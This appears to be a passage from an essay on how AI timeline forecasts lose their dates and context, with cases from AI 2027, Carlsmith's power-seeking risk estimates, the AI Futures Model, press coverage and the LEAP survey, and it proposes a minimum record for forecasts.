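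The year in the scenario's title also no longer matched lead author Kokotajlo's median by the time of publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. According to the project's history, writing began in January 2024, when his median was 2027. Kokotajlo still gave 2027 in January 2025 but had moved to 2028 by February, two months before publication, mainly because of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing for the same project. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so the title was defensible.

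### Keeping the original as it was

FutureSearch, by contrast, has preserved its account of where it disagreed with the rest of the team, *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), as first published. In the article, the company argues, among other things, that real-world experiments lasting weeks or months will slow research and that leading companies may put consumer revenue ahead of building AI for their own use. In a note at the top dated 2 October 2025, it explains that it is keeping the original text as a record of what it predicted. Readers can therefore be confident that nobody has adjusted the arguments in hindsight.

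A preserved article doesn't show whether its authors still agree with it. Its most visible date, in October, is also six months later than the forecast. The forecasters wrote only that *AI 2027* had come out "today", so a hurried reader could date their views to October.

A forecaster can avoid both problems by keeping a fixed copy alongside a current one. The plan for FutureSearch's later chart of researchers' timelines was to update the version on the company's blog and leave a copy elsewhere unchanged.

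### Old inputs under a new date

Updating a model's headline date can hide how old its inputs are. The August 2026 update of the AI Futures Model used December figures for computing power and staff. Halstead disclosed the age of these figures among personal reasons for adjusting the model's output, where someone looking for the model's inputs might not check.

The same update also changed a condition of the forecasts. The project's supporting documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown, for example by governments. The forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that all their future forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, and they edited the documents to match. Someone who now reads a December 2025 forecast alongside the edited documents may assume a condition that not every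 forecaster had in mind. To prevent this, the old wording has to stay available, with the date it stopped applying.

### A new total with old components

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a widely used set of conditional estimates in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working at Open Philanthropy. He multiplied six probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The first is a milestone forecast, based on his own judgment, expert opinion and earlier Open Philanthropy research. The last column below shows how high each probability would have to be for the product to reach 10% if the other five stayed the same.

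| Premise, assuming those above it | 2021 estimate | Needed for a total of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | Impossible |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Impossible |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 78% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Impossible |
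| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 78% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Impossible |
| **Product** | **5%** | |

In May 2022, Carlsmith added notes to the abstract, the introduction and the chapter on probabilities, raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. In the chapter's note, he says that the estimates there "have shifted", but the six probabilities below the note are still those from 2021, which multiply to 5%.

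This makes the 65% hard to reuse, because Carlsmith may have raised it but the notes don't give a new value. Even raising the first premise to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%. Adding the percentage point or two that Carlsmith had suggested for scenarios that don't fit the six premises would still leave the total just short of 10%. A more optimistic view of AI progress therefore can't explain the new total by itself, and Carlsmith must also have raised another premise or made a larger allowance for other scenarios.

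Later users have continued to cite the old components. *AI Probability Trees*, an online summary, reproduces all six and their 5% total under the heading "Joe Carlsmith (2022)". It warns that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses the numbers, but the heading dates them to the year of the higher total, which came later. The mistake is understandable because the version of the report posted in June 2022 still has April 2021 on its first page.

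In 2023, after a group of superforecasters reviewed the report and put the overall risk at 1%, Carlsmith compared their figure with the 5% "in the original report". This was a better label because it identified the version the 5% came from. But the comparison probably understated the disagreement, since the superforecasters' figure was a fifth of the 2021 estimate but less than a tenth of the 2022 one.

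### Histories rebuilt from old posts

Forecasters who keep no dated record of their views have to reconstruct them later. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published such a reconstruction for Kokotajlo and Lifland. Some of Kokotajlo's entries required a lot of interpretation.

| Date of forecast | AGI median in the history | What Kokotajlo had estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
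| Early 2020 | 2050 | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | About 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Median year for automating 99% of fully remote jobs |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI median |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Around 2030", with much uncertainty |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI median |

Lifland, who compiled the history, says that the first two medians are guesses extrapolated from a single probability. The question also changed during the largest shift in the table, from 2050 to 2030 within one year. A point of no return and HLMI could arrive at different times, so part of the 20-year difference may not reflect a change of mind.

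Even recent entries are imprecise, because some forecasters named only a year and Lifland plotted the middle of it. Kokotajlo's median therefore moves six months later on the chart between August and November 2025, from the end of 2029 to mid-2030. If he meant the start of the year by "around 2030", his median didn't move. Two forecasts that each name only a year, such as Kokotajlo's 2027 in January 2025 and 2028 in February, could differ by a few days or by almost two years. Readers can allow for this because Lifland states the mid-year assumption.

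The dates of people's forecasts can be uncertain too. One entry quotes Kokotajlo as saying he joined OpenAI in early 2022, while the next puts this in late 2022, when the median fell from 2029 to 2027. Many of the better-dated entries rely on old public posts that had their own dates.

The reasons for revising a forecast are harder to recover than the date of the revision. Lifland's AGI median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 in mid-2024, and Lifland no longer remembers the exact reasons for either change. They probably include faster progress than expected, Cotra's revision and time spent among people with shorter timelines. If Lifland moved partly because Cotra did, averaging their forecasts as independent opinions counts some of Cotra's reasoning twice.

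Comparisons of many forecasters may record dates even less precisely. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the changing medians of 15 forecasters and organizations, but plots every forecast at one of four times: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Its author apologizes to people whose January 2026 forecasts appear under "late 2025". Kokotajlo gave three different medians between August 2025 and January 2026, so one point cannot represent them all. The rounding has little effect on the broad pattern, in which most of these forecasters moved their medians later during 2025 and those who updated in early 2026 moved them earlier. But a change between January and April 2026 looks slower than it was, because the January forecast is plotted under late 2025.

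### How a new median became a long delay

Newspapers made a different comparison error after the AI Futures Model came out. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which shares its story with the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" the timeline. The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old most likely year with the new model's result with median inputs. The Washington Post had also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median.

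A forecast's most likely year and its median year can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster puts 10% on the years before 2027, 20% on 2027, 15% on 2028 and 10% on 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total probability passes 50%. A reporter who compares the most likely year with the median will find a two-year delay, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

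In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, about two and a half years later if 2028 means the middle of the year. Measured from 2027, the most likely year in the earlier forecast, the shift is about three and a half years. The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but comparing the earlier most likely year with the later median adds about a year to the change.

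The four newspapers also mistakenly treated the model's output with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The model's website initially showed this output and identified the inputs as Lifland's. But the project accepts some responsibility for the confusion between the most likely year and the median, because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. It later published a table that separates the most likely year, the median and the result with median inputs.

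The project also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. The same web address has therefore shown two people's forecasts at different times, and a citation needs to include the access date and the forecaster's name.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

An estimate with the correct date can still mislead if it is reported with the wrong question. In the first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey asked them what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally reported the result as a probability, stating that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

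Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized the question's design on 14 November and raised the problem with percentages on 20 November. By 2 December, the institute had corrected its report and the announcement. It now reports in both that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The two statements can differ a great deal. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is:

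share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is 90% and b is 10%, a share of 23% implies a probability of about 16%. If a is only 60% and b is still 10%, the same share implies 26%. The survey did not ask for a or b, so nobody can recover p from the answers. Some panelists probably also misread the question and gave a probability anyway, so the corrected wording describes the institute's question more accurately than it describes all the panelists' answers.

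Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, agreed to describe the scenarios as the "best matching" ones but defended presenting the results as probabilities. Murphy argued that asking about the panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. This is a good reason to ask the question, since people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but it doesn't make a predicted share a probability. The institute could have asked for both, as titotal suggested.

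The original version remains easy to find, since an automatically generated summary below the corrected announcement still gives a 23% chance of very rapid progress. Both versions have the same number and survey date, so a later user has to check the survey question to tell which is right.

Wording can matter even more for very small probabilities. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events.

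### Practice elsewhere

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor US democracy, gives a separate date for each source when it compares forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) sets experts and the Metaculus community beside three AI forecasting systems:

| Source | Date of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Mantic (AI system) | 16 June |
| Preseen (AI system) | 8 July and 21 July, depending on the type of question |
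| FutureSearch (AI system) | 7–27 July |
| Experts | Cutoff on 27 July |
| Metaculus | 11 August |

These dates show that Metaculus users had up to eight weeks more news than Mantic. The group also keeps resolved and canceled questions in the record. It labels a question as resolved from the day Metaculus recorded the result, which may be later than the event. Someone testing accuracy would need both dates, because a forecast made between them could reflect knowledge of the outcome. The record has a small inconsistency, in that its heading gives 11 August as the last update but the group checked the status of the questions on 19 August.

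Economic forecasters have recorded such dates for decades. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, publishes the response deadlines and release dates of past surveys. It sends out the questionnaire after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, so later users also know which official figures the forecasters could have seen.

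Researchers who follow ACCORD, a 2024 guideline for reporting Delphi studies and other consensus methods in health research, report when the exercise began, how long each step took and how many people took part in each. AI forecasters could adopt these items with little change, but they would also need to record what happens when someone later uses the published estimate in a new forecast.

### A minimum record

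Recording six items would prevent most of these mistakes: the question, the respondents, the elicitation window, the evidence cutoff, later changes and the date of use. The question has to include its definitions and conditions, and the entry for respondents should make clear whether the number is a median, an average or a most likely value. Someone using LEAP's 2050 estimate for AGI on 5 December 2026 could complete the record as follows from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

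| Item | Record | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If most LEAP panelists come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, in what year will this happen? | The announcement gives two definitions of AGI |
| Respondents | LEAP experts; median answer 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 | How many experts answered |
| Elicitation window | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | Nothing |
| Evidence cutoff | 11 May at the latest | How many answered after METR's new result on 8 May |
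| Later changes | No correction found; first time LEAP asked | Whether the institute has revised the definition |
| Date of use | 5 December 2026; age almost seven months | Nothing |

The most serious gap is that AGI has two definitions. In the main text, AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead describes AI that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Because the footnote requires more skill but sets no cost limit, it isn't obvious which definition would be met first. The institute refers readers to the LEAP website for the full question, and a careful user would check there before putting 2050 into a model.

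Writing out the question also shows that 2050 is the year by which panelists expect most of the panel to *agree* that AGI exists. If agreement takes several years, the same experts might give an earlier date for the first system that qualifies as AGI.

The institute could complete the first four items on the day a survey closes and add corrections as they occur. Only the later user can supply the date of use, and that user should pass on the rest of the record with the number. RAND cited the AI Impacts survey by its 2025 publication date, and this practice would have kept the October 2023 date with the citation.

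A model needs a record for each input, which is manageable for the three numbers in the coding uplift formula but tedious for a full simulation. Modelers could at least publish the date of the oldest important input next to the date of the forecast. For the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model, they would add "growth in computing power and staff last updated December 2025" beside the headline result.
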